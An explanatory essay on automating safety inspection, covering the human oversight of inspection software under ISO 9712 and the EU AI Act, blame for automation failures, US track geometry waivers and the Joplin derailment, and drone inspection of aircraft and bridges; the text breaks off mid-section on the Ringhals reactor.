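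ISO 9712 is the international standard for certifying people who do non-destructive testing, which means examining an item without damaging it, for example with ultrasound or X-rays. The standard assigns sorting results by written criteria to Level 1, the lowest of its three certificate levels. So there is no obvious reason why software that sorts as accurately as a Level 1 inspector should not do this work too.

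Rules also protect against a weakness in human judgement. An inspector under pressure can usually find a reason to put off an expensive closure, but a fixed limit makes the delay harder to justify.

The reply is right about applying limits, but that is only part of the judgement. A limit sets the point at which people must act, and an item below it may still be unsafe. FRA acknowledged this when it repealed its runoff limit for track. People also write limits with particular kinds of defect in mind, and our bridge might have two small cracks, each acceptable alone, that are growing towards each other. And somebody has to set the limits. Under ISO 9712, helping to set acceptance criteria where none exist is work for Level 3, the highest certification level.

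A machine can apply a limit, but people must answer for the limit itself and for the cases it does not fit. Even this narrower claim holds only if inspectors recognise exceptional cases. Planners for the Mars rover Opportunity, for example, mistook the Purgatory ripple for an ordinary one. Evidence beyond a certificate is needed to show whether inspectors do better.

### When advice becomes a decision in practice

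The default test identifies who has the formal power to decide, but an inspector can hold that power and still have no influence on the result.

Lack of time is the most common reason an inspector approves the system's findings without checking them. Checking 200 marked pictures at two minutes each takes nearly seven hours. If the owner allows one hour, the inspector has 18 seconds for each picture, which is enough to click "agree" but not to compare the marked line with last year's photograph.

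She may also lack independent evidence. If she has only the cropped picture that the software analysed, with a red box around the line, any shadow or paint mark that misled the software will probably mislead her too. Like the verifier of a suspect rail, she would need a test of her own, which here requires an ultrasonic probe and a way to reach the weld.

Some inspectors have the time and evidence to assess the software's answer but no authority to reject it. If only a regional manager can overrule the software, the inspector's disagreement is just advice, and the software's answer takes effect unless the manager acts. The default test should then be based on what happens if the manager does nothing.

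Penalties can push an inspector to accept the software's answer even when no rule requires her to. Suppose the software calls the line a scratch, and the inspector is 70 percent sure that it is a crack. If she closes the bridge and is wrong, everyone will know the next day that she caused the traffic jam. If she accepts the software's answer and is wrong, the crack may stay hidden for years, and she can blame the software. Suppose the penalty to her is 10 in the first case and 2 in the second. Her expected penalty is then 0.3 × 10 = 3 for disagreeing and 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 for agreeing, so she has good reason to agree with a result she believes is false. The numbers are invented, but the same result holds whenever the first penalty is sufficiently larger than the second.

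This is different from automation bias, in which people follow the software because they trust it too much. Better training might help with that, but it won't help an inspector who already knows that the software is probably wrong. An owner also can't detect the problem by counting how often inspectors disagree with the software, since a very low rate could mean either that the software is excellent or that the inspectors are intimidated.

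### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act is the most general law that deals with these problems. Its rule on human oversight applies to AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Under the July 2026 version on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the companies that supply these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system safely.

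None of this requires a person to approve an output before it takes effect. Software that closes bridges by itself could comply, as long as someone can reopen the bridge and switch the software off. Article 14 requires prior approval in only one case, the remote identification of people by their faces or other biometric features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for uses such as policing and border control.

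Article 14 addresses some of the ways advice turns into a decision. It requires that the people overseeing the system be able to override it. Article 26, as adopted in 2024, adds that the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article mentions penalties for disagreeing with the system.

Companies do not yet have to comply with the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Lawmakers postponed both dates partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published one harmonised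 standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the others.

### Which inspection systems does it cover?

Many inspection systems will probably stay outside Article 14 even then. An AI system can be high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent conformity assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count detecting worn safety-related parts as a possible safety function, which would seem to bring in a lot of inspection software.

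But Article 14 does not apply directly to products covered by Section B of Annex I, which includes the laws on civil aviation, railways and motor vehicles. In July 2026 lawmakers moved machinery to Section B too, which takes it out of the Act's technical obligations for high-risk AI, according to the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP. The Act requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules for aviation and railways, so something like Article 14 may still reach these industries.

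The infrastructure route in Annex III covers safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. This does not include railways, but it can include road bridges. In the European Commission's draft examples, a system that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges is high-risk, because people could die if it failed to detect one. A predictive maintenance tool is not high-risk, because it is one precaution among several. A robot that patrols a heating plant is not high-risk either, because it can detect problems but cannot intervene. By this reasoning, the software that marks our dark line would probably not be high-risk.

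That reasoning has a gap when a system misses a problem. The Commission writes that if a system warns electricity grid operators about coming outages, a wrong warning creates no outage. This is true of false alarms, but when the system misses a coming outage, operators who have come to rely on it may not look for the problem themselves. The Commission answers that other safeguards remain, which is a good answer as long as they do. If a plant's owner stops the manual rounds because a robot now patrols the building, the robot has become the main safeguard. The Commission takes misses more seriously in its draft on regulated products, which lists false negatives among the failures that can make an AI system a safety component.

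The Commission also treats advice inconsistently, though for a legal reason. The Act exempts some Annex III systems from high-risk status if they only do preparatory work. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that, under the draft guidelines, a system that produces a specific recommendation cannot use this exemption. Yet infrastructure software that only informs people does not count as a safety component, so it does not need the exemption. A crack detector could therefore influence every decision to close a bridge and still not be high-risk.

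Suppliers also have some say, because a recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, ties a safety function to the purpose that the provider states and excludes systems meant solely for user assistance. A supplier might therefore describe a crack detector as an assistant for inspectors. I would not expect that to succeed easily for a product whose purpose is to find dangerous cracks, but the boundary is unsettled. The draft guidelines date from May and quote the older definition of a safety component. They are also not binding, according to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the interpretation.

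### Aviation, nuclear power and the person who signs

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its own scale in its 2024 concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*. At level 1A, the AI system helps a person gather and analyse information, and at 1B it supports the person's decision. At level 2A, it takes decisions and carries them out under the person's direction. The person keeps full authority at all three levels. At level 2B, the system decides and acts while the person supervises with partial authority. At level 3A, people have only limited power to intervene, and at 3B they have none.

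Marking the dark line would be level 1A, and recommending a closure would be level 1B. Software that clears pictures is harder to place, because it advises the inspector on the pictures it passes on and decides on the rest itself. A single level for the whole system wouldn't show that difference. EASA's detailed guidance in the paper stops at level 2. In November 2025, the agency opened a consultation on its first formal proposal for trustworthy AI in aviation.

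In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of the United Kingdom, the United States and Canada published joint principles in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They recommend considering how autonomous an AI system is together with how serious its failure would be. This is more useful than considering autonomy alone, because a system that sorts photographs of a canteen roof may work in the same way as one that sorts echoes from a reactor vessel, even though a failure in the second would be more serious. The principles are not binding, and operators still have to satisfy each country's existing nuclear rules, whatever technology they use.

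For many inspections, the older rules on certifying people matter more than any of these. ISO 9712 requires training, experience, examinations and regular eyesight tests. A Level 1 holder may carry out a test under supervision, but interpreting the results and evaluating them against the applicable codes requires Level 2. Where a contract or regulation requires a certified person, software cannot fill the role, because only people can be certified under the standard.

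This guarantees that a human signs the report, but not that a human makes each decision in it. A Level 2 inspector may sign a report on 10,000 pictures after looking at only the 210 that the software did not clear, even though she is qualified to interpret all of them.

### Who answers for a missed crack?

If one of the cleared pictures showed a crack and the bridge later fails, investigators will find the inspector's name on the report. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist M. C. Elish argues that blame for an accident often falls on a person who had little control over the automated system involved. Elish compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In this comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

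Her main cases are the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. At Three Mile Island, a light suggested that a valve was closed when it was stuck open. On the Air France flight, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in a confusing situation they had hardly practised. Public accounts of both accidents still focused on human error.

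These are two selected histories, so they show that the pattern exists but not how common it is. In *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars when Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people to assign blame in imaginary crashes of cars under shared human and machine control. When both had made a mistake, people put less of the blame on the machine, which gives the pattern some experimental support. Courts and employers may judge differently from volunteers reading short scenarios.

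One reply to Elish is that the human operator sometimes deserves the blame. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over when necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board found that she had been looking at her phone, and gave this as the probable cause of her failure to respond. She could have watched the road instead, so she had some control.

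The Board also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages. The car's software had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact without correctly identifying her, and Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was at fault, but the outcome still resembles what Elish describes, because she took the criminal blame for a failure she shared with the company.

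People may check more carefully when they have to answer for the result. Linda Skitka and colleagues found some support for this in 2000, when participants held accountable for accuracy made fewer automation-bias errors. But accountability can only improve checks that a person is able to make, and our inspector can't find a crack in a picture she never receives. If she expects to be blamed anyway, the safest course for her is to demand closures whenever she can, which will give the owner more false alarms.

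Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people the responsibility to prevent harm without the means to do so. The remedy is then to give those people more control or move the responsibility elsewhere.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will shift some liability to manufacturers. From 9 December 2026, it treats software as a product and allows people injured by a defective product to claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. Claimants must still show that the product was defective, which is difficult for a detector known to miss 1 crack in 20. The directive covers only compensation, so it does not protect an inspector from prosecution or from losing her certificate.

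The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) that it should be possible to trace an outcome to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts responsibility for its effects. This person need not be the one closest to the accident. For the pictures the software cleared, the best candidate is whoever chose the threshold for clearing them. The report on our bridge could carry two signatures, the inspector's for the 210 pictures she examined and an engineer's for the threshold that removed the other 9,790. The engineer would need the authority to lower that threshold when the evidence justified it, even if the inspector then had more pictures to examine than the budget allowed.

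## What has the partial automation of US track inspection shown?

American railroads use both people and machines to inspect their track. Federal rules require inspectors to check busy main lines by eye twice a week, usually from a hi-rail vehicle, a road vehicle with extra wheels for running on rails. Railroads also run measuring cars over the same lines, mostly by choice. Since 2018 they have asked the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) to let them run these cars more often and do fewer visual inspections. The results so far show what each method can find and how hard it is to tell whether one can replace the other.

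### What a geometry car can detect

A track geometry measurement system (TGMS) measures the distance between the two rails (gage), the difference in their heights (crosslevel) and how quickly that difference changes along the track (warp). It also measures how far each rail deviates sideways (alignment) or up and down (profile).

To measure a dip by hand, an inspector stretches a string along the rail and measures the gap at its middle. A TGMS calculates the same quantity, called the mid-chord offset:

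offset = y(middle) − [y(start) + y(end)] / 2

Here y is the rail's height when measuring profile, or its sideways position when measuring alignment. On Class 4 track, where passenger trains may run at up to 80 miles an hour, the profile may be off by no more than 2 inches over a 62-foot string.

A track geometry measurement system (TGMS) is much more precise than a person. The Federal Railroad Administration's report to Congress, *Automatic Track Geometry Measurement System Technology Test Programs*, puts the system's error in gage at 0.04 inches, or about a millimetre. An inspector with good hand tools is more likely to be within an eighth of an inch. A TGMS on a full-size railcar also measures the track under load, which matters because a rail that looks level may sink under a train. The newest systems ride in ordinary trains without a crew to operate them and send their findings to an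 office, where someone checks them before field staff act.

A TGMS cannot detect a problem that has not yet moved the rails. In an FRA field test, at least one inspector noticed that a culvert pipe under the track had apparently separated. Water had washed away some of the ballast, the crushed stone that holds the track in place. The TGMS reported nothing because the rails had not shifted far enough. It might have detected the problem later, but the risk of a derailment would have grown in the meantime.

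The system in that test also filtered out anything shorter than about 4 or 5 feet, so it could not detect a rough rail surface. It was poor at finding raised spikes and moderately decayed ties, the beams that support the rails. Brad Kerchof, a former director of research and tests at the railroad Norfolk Southern, adds to this list loose joints, many faults in switches, and trees that hide signals. He explains in FreightWaves' *FRA slows Class I railroad implementation of improved track and train inspections* that he favours more automation, so his list does not reflect union opposition to it.

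### Inspectors and machines on the same track

The Federal Railroad Administration's *Quantification of the Sensitivity of Two Prevalent Track Inspection Systems* (2017), which includes the field test with the culvert, is the most useful direct comparison of the two methods. It covered 11 miles of one railroad in Virginia and 13 miles of another in Texas.

At each site, four FRA inspectors took turns riding in the passenger seat of a hi-rail vehicle. They could tell the driver to slow down, stop or back up, and they pressed a button whenever they saw something that would normally make them get out and look. A TGMS on a second hi-rail vehicle made four runs over the same track. The TGMS supplier provided four experienced data editors, who each reviewed one run from Virginia and one from Texas and deleted the alerts they thought were false.

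An experienced track inspection consultant decided which places were really defective. He looked over each line before the tests, then spent two days there afterwards checking every place that an inspector or the TGMS had reported. The researchers divided the track into 160-foot segments, 363 in Virginia and 429 in Texas, to count hits, misses and false alarms.

On average, the inspectors missed 57 percent of the defects and had a false alarm rate of 8 percent, while the edited TGMS missed 66 percent and had a false alarm rate of 0.7 percent. Overall sensitivity did not differ reliably between the two. Because their data did not follow the normal curves that d' assumes, the researchers measured sensitivity with a related index that does not require them.

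These averages combine four overlapping categories of defect, whose rates differ considerably. The table gives the rates for each category, calculated from the study's results for individual participants.

| Defects counted | Inspectors' misses | Edited TGMS misses | Inspectors' false alarms | Edited TGMS false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything that needs maintenance | 61% | 86% | 3% | 0.7% |
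| Safety-critical only | 56% | 64% | 10% | 0.9% |
| Needs maintenance, geometry at least partly to blame | 54% | 64% | 9% | 0.5% |
| Safety-critical, geometry at least partly to blame | 56% | 50% | 11% | 0.8% |

The inspectors were more sensitive to the full range of maintenance problems, while the TGMS was more sensitive to safety-critical geometry faults, which it is built to find. FRA found no reliable difference in the other two categories.

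The 8 percent false alarm rate makes the inspectors seem less accurate than they were. They had instructions to report any deteriorated track, so a report of a worn but not yet dangerous tie counted as a hit in the first row and a false alarm in the second. By the first row's standard, which is the fair test, 344 of the inspectors' 408 reports were correct (84 percent), as were 120 of the 135 from the edited TGMS (89 percent).

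Results also varied widely between inspectors. In Texas, the most successful inspector found 83 of 131 places that needed maintenance, and the least successful found 26.

Both methods had a response bias towards "no defect". The researchers suspected that the editors' training had taught them to avoid false alarms, since a needless speed restriction costs money immediately, while a missed defect may never cause an accident. They objected to calling the misses human error, because managers set the incentives. The software's thresholds also contributed, because it reported only dips that exceeded the legal limit. A 1.75-inch dip on Class 4 track therefore produced no alert.

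FRA points out that a high miss rate may be acceptable if inspections are frequent and the defect grows slowly. Frequent inspections help less if the same condition hides the defect each time.

### Why editing was not a second look

The researchers had expected the edited TGMS to do better than the inspectors because it follows a measurement with a human review. They wrote that two looks could in theory raise sensitivity (d') by 44 percent. The usual rule, which multiplies d' by the square root of 2 for two equally good and independent looks, gives 41 percent. Since the edited TGMS did no better than the inspectors overall, they concluded that the editors were not taking a second look at the same information.

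That comparison only weakly supports the conclusion, because the study did not score the TGMS without its editors. Without their editing, the machine might have done worse than the inspectors.

The way the editors worked is a better argument. They saw traces of the data around each alert, but no track charts or satellite pictures, and could only keep or delete the alert. Like any reviewer who sees only alerts, they could not add what the machine had missed, such as the washed-out culvert, and every alert they wrongly deleted became another miss.

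The study was also small, with only a few people and 24 miles of track, and FRA recruited inspectors who were available instead of choosing them at random. The inspectors had to stay in the vehicle. Normally they would get out to examine anything suspicious, which would probably have removed some of their false alarms. The TGMS came from a single supplier and rode on a light vehicle that may not have pressed the rails down as a railcar would. The results were checked only against the consultant's opinion, and the people he was assessing were allowed to help him check. A study this small could easily miss a real difference between the methods, so it doesn't show that they are equally good.

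### The railroads' test programmes

In September 2018, FRA let BNSF, one of the largest US freight railroads, reduce visual inspections on 1,348 miles of track while running geometry cars more often. Inspectors then checked the track between twice a month and three times a week, depending on the location and class of track. Five other large railroads received similar permission. Norfolk Southern reduced visual inspections in stages to two a month on about 1,000 miles of track between Virginia and Ohio, and planned at least three automated runs a month.

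The railroads reported good results. Norfolk Southern's rate of track defects fell nearly fivefold, according to FreightWaves. BNSF had expanded its programme to its main route between Chicago and Los Angeles, where the rate of geometry defects was 63 percent lower in three months of 2021 than in 2020. In 2021, FRA told Congress that no train had derailed because of track geometry on any of the test lines. However, geometry caused only 35 main-line derailments nationwide that year, so a few lines could easily have had none by luck.

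The lower defect rates show that frequent measurement works. The cars found geometry faults, crews repaired them, and later runs found fewer. But the railroads changed two things at once, and their headline results don't cover loose joints or blocked drains that inspectors might find later if they come less often.

Norfolk Southern's inspectors found defects in switches and similar trackwork at a higher rate during the test, which the railroad attributed to their having more time to look. That is plausible, but the rate would also have risen if more defects had built up between visits.

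A larger problem is that several of the railroads never reduced visual inspections below the legal minimum during their tests, as the Federal Railroad Administration (2025) noted in its decision on a later request. Their results therefore can't show what happens below that minimum.

An advisory committee of railroads, unions and suppliers met 11 times to discuss the data but could not agree on new rules. Meanwhile, FRA refused in 2022 to let BNSF and Norfolk Southern expand their programmes. BNSF went to court, and in June 2024 a federal appeals court ordered FRA to allow the expansion.

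### BNSF's count

BNSF's best-known evidence is a count it gave FRA, which Stephens (2024) reported in *Federal court orders FRA to allow BNSF Railway to expand track inspection*. Its inspectors found 4,796 geometry defects over 39.2 million miles, while its geometry cars found 64,657 in the same period over 97 percent fewer miles.

That is 13 times as many defects and, by rough arithmetic, about 450 times as many per mile. The difference per mile is partly due to the schedule, since an inspector who passes the same spot twice a week has little new to find on most trips. Many of the defects the machine found may also have been too small to see from a moving vehicle.

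BNSF did the count itself while seeking permission to cut visual inspections, but its figures agree with other accounts. The Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division, the union that represents track inspectors, accepted that the cars found more geometry defects. It objected that inspectors also look for bad drainage, failing joints, faulty switches and overgrown vegetation. BNSF's comparison left these out and covered only the geometry defects that the cars were built to find.

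### Ninety percent and 26 percent

Each side in this dispute has a favourite percentage, and the two figures measure different things.

The Association of American Railroads (AAR), which represents the large freight railroads, says automated inspection has in some cases reduced geometry defects by 90 percent. A spokesman gave this figure to the lawyer Matthew Leffler for a column in FreightWaves, without showing how it was calculated. It describes the fall in defects over time in the most favourable cases. Both published results above are smaller, at 80 percent (the fivefold fall) and 63 percent (BNSF), so the AAR figure presumably comes from another line or period.

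The track workers' union says that machines can detect only 26 percent of track defects and that only people can detect the rest. Its president, Tony Cardwell, gave Congress a slightly different version in June 2025, saying that inspectors are trained to find 27 types of defect and that machines can detect about 27 percent of them. The train crews' union, SMART-TD (2025), quoted him in its objection to the railroads' latest request. Seven types out of 27 is 26 percent, which is probably how the track workers' union reached its figure.

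The union's 26 percent is the share of defect types that the machine can detect, not the share of defects. If most of the defects on a line belong to those seven types, the machine may find well over 26 percent of them. The figure also doesn't reflect how dangerous each type is.

Both percentages could therefore be correct, but neither measures how many derailments each method can prevent. Accident records give a rough idea. In 2021, track problems caused 97 reportable derailments on US main lines, and geometry accounted for 35 of them, or 36 percent. Other machines can find some of the remaining causes, such as cracks inside the rail.

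### The derailment at Joplin

On 25 September 2021, an Amtrak passenger train derailed at 77 miles an hour on BNSF track near Joplin, Montana. Three passengers died and 49 people needed treatment for injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Derailment of Amtrak Passenger Train 7 on BNSF Railway Track* (2023) attributes the derailment to a combination of four problems in one curve: worn rail, a joint that sank under passing trains, unstable ground beneath the track, and rails that had shifted sideways. The investigators could not confirm that any of these problems was a violation on its own.

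BNSF's inspector had ridden over the curve two days earlier and recorded no defects. He had met the legal requirement of two inspections a week, but his workload left little time for anything else. He worked about 224 hours over 17 days that September, an average of 13 hours a day. On the day of his last inspection, he was responsible for nearly 127 miles of track. He had not walked the curve since the autumn of 2020.

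He had noticed the problem, however. BNSF had put in a short replacement rail with bolted joints in July, and he had felt a rougher ride there since. On his last trip, he pointed out the joints to a supervisor riding with him, but they did not stop to look.

Geometry cars had not recorded a defect either, though they measured the curve five times between mid-July and 1 September. A vehicle/track interaction system, which uses sensors on a train to detect how it reacts to the track, also raised no alert when a locomotive carried it over the curve five days before the accident.

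The investigators used video from passing trains to reconstruct the last few hours before the derailment. At 1:30 p.m., the rails were less than an inch out of line. Twelve minutes later, the next train's camera showed a shift of 3 inches, give or take an inch. The passenger train derailed at 3:56 p.m.

Twice-weekly inspections and monthly geometry car runs were unlikely to catch a fault that developed this fast. The NTSB concluded that sensors on the trains that crossed the curve that day could have warned BNSF in time. It recommended such sensors for all trains that large railroads and intercity passenger services run on main lines. It also wanted the most serious alerts to slow trains automatically until someone had walked the track.

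The Board also wanted walking inspections, because an inspector on foot would probably have seen how far the joints had deteriorated and might have persuaded BNSF to repair them before the rails shifted. Although sensors can detect a sudden change between visits, a person can recognise several minor faults that are dangerous together, so the Board wrote that automated inspections should supplement people, not replace them.

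Its case for walking inspections depends on how BNSF would have responded to the inspector's report. He had already told a supervisor about the joints, but no action followed.

Three of the Board's recommendations from Joplin were still open when The Independent examined FRA's record in *Rail regulators accused of ignoring safety recommendations after shocking number of accidents*. FRA had fully carried out five of the 81 recommendations the Board sent it from 2015 to 2024.

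### What happens to the inspector's time?

The curve at Joplin was getting the full two visual inspections a week, so Joplin doesn't show that cutting them is dangerous. It helps the railroads' case in one respect, because the inspector spent his days driving over track to meet the legal minimum and so had no time to get out and look at a joint that worried him.

Kerchof bases this argument on his years as an inspector. He would rather leave track geometry to the machines and spend the time saved on known trouble spots. He thinks inspectors who know their line can still find washouts and loose joints even if they visit less often. Railroads add that fewer trips mean fewer injuries to inspectors, and that people who used to look for defects could repair them instead.

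The unions reply that no rule stops a railroad from running geometry cars as often as it likes. A waiver, FRA's permission to depart from a rule, only lets it do visual inspections less often. This is a strong point, and the railroads' best answer is that they will not pay for more measurement unless they can save on inspectors. Gary Wolf, a derailment investigator who supports them, compares running both systems in full to installing automatic toll gates and keeping all the toll collectors.

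If so, the saving may come from cutting the hours that are supposed to go into better inspections. Kerchof worries about this too. A railroad that cut inspections from twice a week to twice a month could give each inspector four times as much track and lay off three of every four inspectors. He calls that unacceptable and asks who would check the lines after a flood warning, when every inspector is needed at once.

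Some passenger railroads have done fewer visual track inspections for decades. The Long Island Rail Road inspects visually once a week and runs a crewed geometry car every three months, under a waiver from the 1970s. FRA treats this case separately because commuter lines have different equipment and traffic.

### The December 2025 waiver

In April 2025, AAR asked FRA to relax the rules for all its members. On 5 December, FRA granted part of the request through a five-year waiver open to any railroad.

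| | What AAR requested | What FRA granted |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections | Two a month | One a week |
| TGMS runs | One a month | At least one a month |
| Time to act on an ordinary geometry defect | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| Time to act on a severe geometry defect | 48 hours | None: at once |
| Return to full visual inspection | After two months above a defect limit | From the next inspection week |

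A geometry defect is "severe" here if trains would have to slow by two or more speed classes for the track to meet the standards again.

Under the waiver, a qualified person must still review the TGMS data, and every alert counts as a defect unless that person finds it erroneous. Someone must then go to the spot and measure it. Treating alerts as defects by default favours safety when the reviewer is unsure, unlike the habits FRA suspected among the editors in 2017.

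One weakness of the deadlines is that the 24 hours begin when the reviewer validates the data, not when the car passes over the defect. FRA requires prompt review but sets no time limit for it. Trains keep running in the meantime, as they do with a suspect weld.

To keep the reduced schedule, a railroad must have no more than 2.0 geometry defects per 100 miles tested, and no more than 0.1 severe ones. A group of lines with 1,000 miles of testing may therefore have up to 20 defects, including one severe defect. BNSF's older count works out to roughly 5 or 6 defects per 100 miles, so the new limit is demanding if that count used a similar definition.

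A railroad calculates both figures by the Saturday after each TGMS run. If either is too high, visual inspections on the whole group go back to twice a week until both are within the limits. The railroad proposes the groups and can change them only once a year. The average for a large group could mask a bad stretch, although every defect on it would still need attention. FRA also forbids railroads from slowing trains just before a test and speeding them up again afterwards without repairing the track, which would make the track look better than it is.

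The limits cover only defects that a TGMS can measure. If loose joints and blocked culverts became more common because inspectors came less often, neither figure would rise, and the extra inspections would not resume. BNSF's earlier waiver also had a measure based on the defects that people found. The new waiver requires railroads to report those defects every month but sets no number at which the extra inspections must resume. FRA can pause a railroad's waiver after derailments, or if its own inspectors' findings differ widely from the railroad's, but someone has to notice the problem and decide to pause it.

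None of the waiver's 14 conditions limits how much track one inspector may cover. A railroad could meet all of them and still give its inspectors territories as large as the one at Joplin.

### The waiver in 2026

CSX, which runs much of the freight network in the eastern United States, planned to start using the waiver on 1 July 2026. Its plan covered more than 4,500 miles of track and 12 measuring vehicles: nine uncrewed boxcars, two traditional geometry cars and one locomotive-based system. BNSF asked to extend its own waiver, due to expire in January, by six months on three territories, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Notice of Petition for Extension of Waiver of Compliance* (2025). Leffler reports that members of Congress have proposed bills that would keep both automated and human inspections mandatory.

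Norfolk Southern's waiver took effect on 2 August on the line through Altoona, Pennsylvania, according to the track workers' union. Trains derailed near the city on 11 August and 23 October. Norfolk Southern told the Altoona Mirror (*Norfolk Southern*, 2026) that it had not reduced visual inspections in the region and was using automated inspections in addition to them. If that is correct, the two derailments are not evidence of the effects of less frequent visual inspection.

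Trains had also derailed nearby in February and March, before the waiver began. One of those derailments had a mechanical cause and the other a track problem, according to WPSU's *Third train derailment this year near Horseshoe Curve* (2026). Norfolk Southern reported the causes to FRA, which investigates only the most serious accidents. A fifth derailment followed on 1 December, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern cars derail again in Altoona* (2026). It was the twentieth on the railroad's tracks in the county since 2014, which makes 2026 an unusually bad year there. The railroad's October statement about its inspections doesn't cover the December derailment.

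Better evidence should come from the monthly reports that the waiver requires and that FRA has promised to publish in its docket. Railroads must list every derailment on the lines concerned and every defect, say whether a person or a TGMS found each defect, and report how much they have actually reduced visual inspections. FRA plans to use the first year's results to decide whether to allow further cuts. It will not accept data from railroads that never reduced their inspections as evidence that a reduction is safe, so on Norfolk Southern's account, its August and October results from Altoona would not count.

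## How much of the inspection of aircraft, bridges and nuclear plants runs without a person?

Machines collect much of the data used to inspect aircraft, bridges and nuclear plants, but people still make the safety judgement. In at least one nuclear plant, software also makes the first search for defects. Railroads can similarly measure their track without a crew on board, but a qualified person still reviews the data and decides what to do about a defect.

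### Airliners

After a lightning strike, an airline has to search the aircraft's skin for small burns and holes before it flies again. Technicians used to do this from lifts, or in harnesses on top of the fuselage. In early 2024 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepted a plan by Delta Air Lines to use drones instead, and Delta added the method to the maintenance manual for its whole mainline fleet, according to Delta's *Industry first*.

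Aviation Week's *Delta TechOps Drives Progress On Drone Inspections* describes how a Delta technician types the aircraft's registration number into a tablet and selects the area to inspect. The drone then follows a flight plan based on a 3D model of that aircraft, so nobody has to steer it. At an earlier stage, when Delta could use the drones only for things like paint blemishes, a pilot supervised each flight and took control only in an emergency, according to Delta Air Lines' *I fly drones at Delta*.

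The automation ends once the photographs are taken. Delta's maintenance team reviews every one, often while the drone is still flying, and must decide that the aircraft is airworthy before it can return to service.

Delta's drones can photograph a narrowbody aircraft in less than 90 minutes and a widebody in less than two hours, while manual inspections average about 16 hours, according to Aviation Week's *Aircraft Inspections With Drones Accelerate Toward Next Evolution*. This comparison overstates the time saved, because the 16 hours are labour-hours shared among several people and the drone times exclude reviewing the photos. Dejan Borota, who runs Delta's drone supplier Mainblades, says a reviewer needs 20 to 30 seconds per photo and describes sets of 200 to 800 photos. At that rate, a person needs between one and seven hours to review a set.

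The drone still saves labour, but reviewing the pictures is now the slow part. Korean Air is developing a swarm of four drones that it says cuts inspection time by 75 percent compared with one drone. Borota doubts this helps much, because people would have to look through the pictures just as slowly afterwards.

Donecle, a French competitor, wants software to remove the easy pictures, perhaps 500 out of 1,000. The software would then make the decision on every picture it removed, as in the bridge example. Donecle's chief executive does not expect regulators to qualify AI fully for such tasks until around 2028. Delta says it needs many more conversations with regulators before it can discuss its plans.

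Approval for the drones themselves does not easily carry over from one country or operator to another. Switzerland approved Jet Aviation's use of drones for general visual inspections in 2024. When the company brought the service to the United States in May 2026, it offered it only for inspections not covered by the regulations, such as those before a sale, as Asian Aviation's *Jet Aviation launches drone/AI inspection tech* (2026) reports. Japan Airlines is still comparing Donecle's pictures with the results of ordinary inspections in its own hangars, according to Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Les drones d’inspection de Donecle s’essaient à la flotte de Japan Airlines* (2026), although aircraft manufacturers already list the drone in their maintenance manuals.

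### Bridges

Drones also photograph bridges, and some research systems do part of the damage detection. The civil engineer Burcu Akinci describes one, ARIA, in the STRUCTURE magazine article *Humans and Drones Must Work Together*. An inspector on the ground tells the drone which part of the bridge to cover. The drone takes photographs and laser scans, and software turns them into a 3D model and marks possible damage for the inspector to examine more thoroughly.

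ARIA came out of university research. A US state that used such a system for a routine bridge inspection would still have to send people. The National Bridge Inspection Standards, which the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) revised in 2022, require a qualified team leader to be at the bridge throughout. For steel members whose failure could bring down the bridge, they also require someone to inspect from within arm's length, which a drone can help with but can't replace.

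Filming a defect does not ensure that anyone detects it. In May 2021, inspectors found a fracture through most of a main steel beam on the Hernando de Soto Bridge, which carries a motorway over the Mississippi at Memphis, and the authorities closed the bridge for months. Arkansas's transportation department then confirmed that a consultant's drone had filmed damage at the same place two years earlier, but nobody had acted on the video. The department's inspector had missed the damage in both 2019 and 2020, and the department dismissed him.

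### A reactor lid at Ringhals

The Ringhals nuclear plant in Sweden has automated more of the detection. The lid of a pressurised water reactor has 60 to 80 openings, called penetrations, for the tubes through which operators control the reaction. Heat and pressure can crack the metal around them, so during shutdowns a probe scans each penetration with ultrasound. EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025) compares the data from one lid to a strip four miles long, on which a flaw might take up a quarter of an inch. Analysts normally review all the data in shifts, day and night.

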